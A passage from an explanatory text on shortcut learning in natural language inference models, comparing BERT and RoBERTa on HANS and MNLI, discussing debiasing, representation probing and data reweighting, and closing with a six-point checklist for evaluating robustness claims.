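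A model should ignore the first kind of cue altogether. For the second kind, it has to learn how the cue combines with the rest of the sentence, and each combination may need its own examples. HANS tests particular combinations, such as overlap with a passive verb, that are rare in MNLI. Joshi and colleagues compared it with MNLI items in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise:

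| | HANS, entailed | HANS, others | MNLI, entailed | MNLI, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

If overlap alone decided the answer, both models would also fail on the non-entailed MNLI items. Part of the failure on HANS therefore comes from unfamiliar grammar. A method that teaches a model to handle passives could raise its HANS score without changing how it uses overlap elsewhere.

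Balancing the data does not solve this problem. The researchers trained RoBERTa only on high-overlap items, with equal numbers of each label so that overlap could not predict the answer. It still did badly on low-overlap items, especially entailed ones. An entailed high-overlap item might require the vocabulary to recognise that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap one might require the world knowledge to infer that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place. When the cue was instead a meaningless "!!" added to some hypotheses, a model trained on one group did about equally well on the other.

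Erasing the cue from the model's representations can do harm. Removing information about overlap greatly lowered accuracy on non-entailed items with high overlap, while removing information about "!!" had little effect. LEACE's poor results fit this pattern.

Methods that improve HANS scores usually leave the shortcut encoded in the model. Mendelson and Belinkov trained a simple classifier to tell from BERT's representation of an item whether the hypothesis was a continuous part of the premise. They measured how easy this was by compression, the factor by which the representation shortens an encoding of the correct answers. On MNLI, compression rose from 3.2 with ordinary training to 4.7 with one version of the focal loss, while accuracy on non-entailed HANS items of this kind rose from 6.5% to 57.6%.

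In six of seven combinations of dataset and cue, models that did better on the shortcut test also tended to have more readable shortcuts. The exception was negation in MNLI, and each correlation rests on only six to eight models. Joshi and colleagues' explanation is that a model must represent "not" in some form to understand "not good". A readable cue therefore does not prove that the model misuses it. But the cue remains available to the model, so a better score on one test does not guarantee that the model will handle the cue correctly in combinations the test does not cover.

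Removing one shortcut from the data can strengthen another. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) reweighted four datasets to make thousands of single words each occur equally often with every label. They measured word pairs only for the datasets in which the reweighting had worked. The table shows how far the label shares were from balanced on average, where 0 means perfectly balanced.

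| | Single words, before → after | Word pairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |
| MNLI | 0.022 → 0.084 | – |

RoBERTa models trained on the reweighted SNLI and QQP data were still more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the single-word cues again through the word pairs.

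### A checklist for reported gains

These results suggest six checks for any claim that a method has made a model more robust:

1. **Both labels.** Report accuracy separately for items where the shortcut gives the right answer and items where it gives the wrong one. Add AUC or another measure that ignores the threshold.
2. **The ordinary test.** Report in-distribution accuracy for the same trained models, and compare them with ordinary models that score about as well on it.
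3. **A different shortcut.** A method aimed at word overlap should also face a test of negation or of cues in the hypothesis. In their NLI experiments, Utama and colleagues tested each model only on the shortcut it was trained to avoid.
4. **Several seeds.** The 12.58-point gain for BERT is well outside the variation between runs, but smaller gains often are not. That method's HANS score had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so it would take about 20 runs to bring the standard error of the mean down to one point.
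5. **A sham corruption.** For methods with a shortcut-only model, one option is to exchange its predictions at random among training items with the same label. The main model then gets the same set of weights, but they no longer identify the items with a shortcut. Only the gain beyond this control is evidence that the corruption found the right items.
6. **No tuning on the target.** Researchers should choose the corruption, its strength and the moment to stop training without using the target test or items built like it. The HANS results of Puli and colleagues fail this check, since they tuned on HANS training items. Confidence regularisation avoids part of this problem because it has no strength setting to tune.
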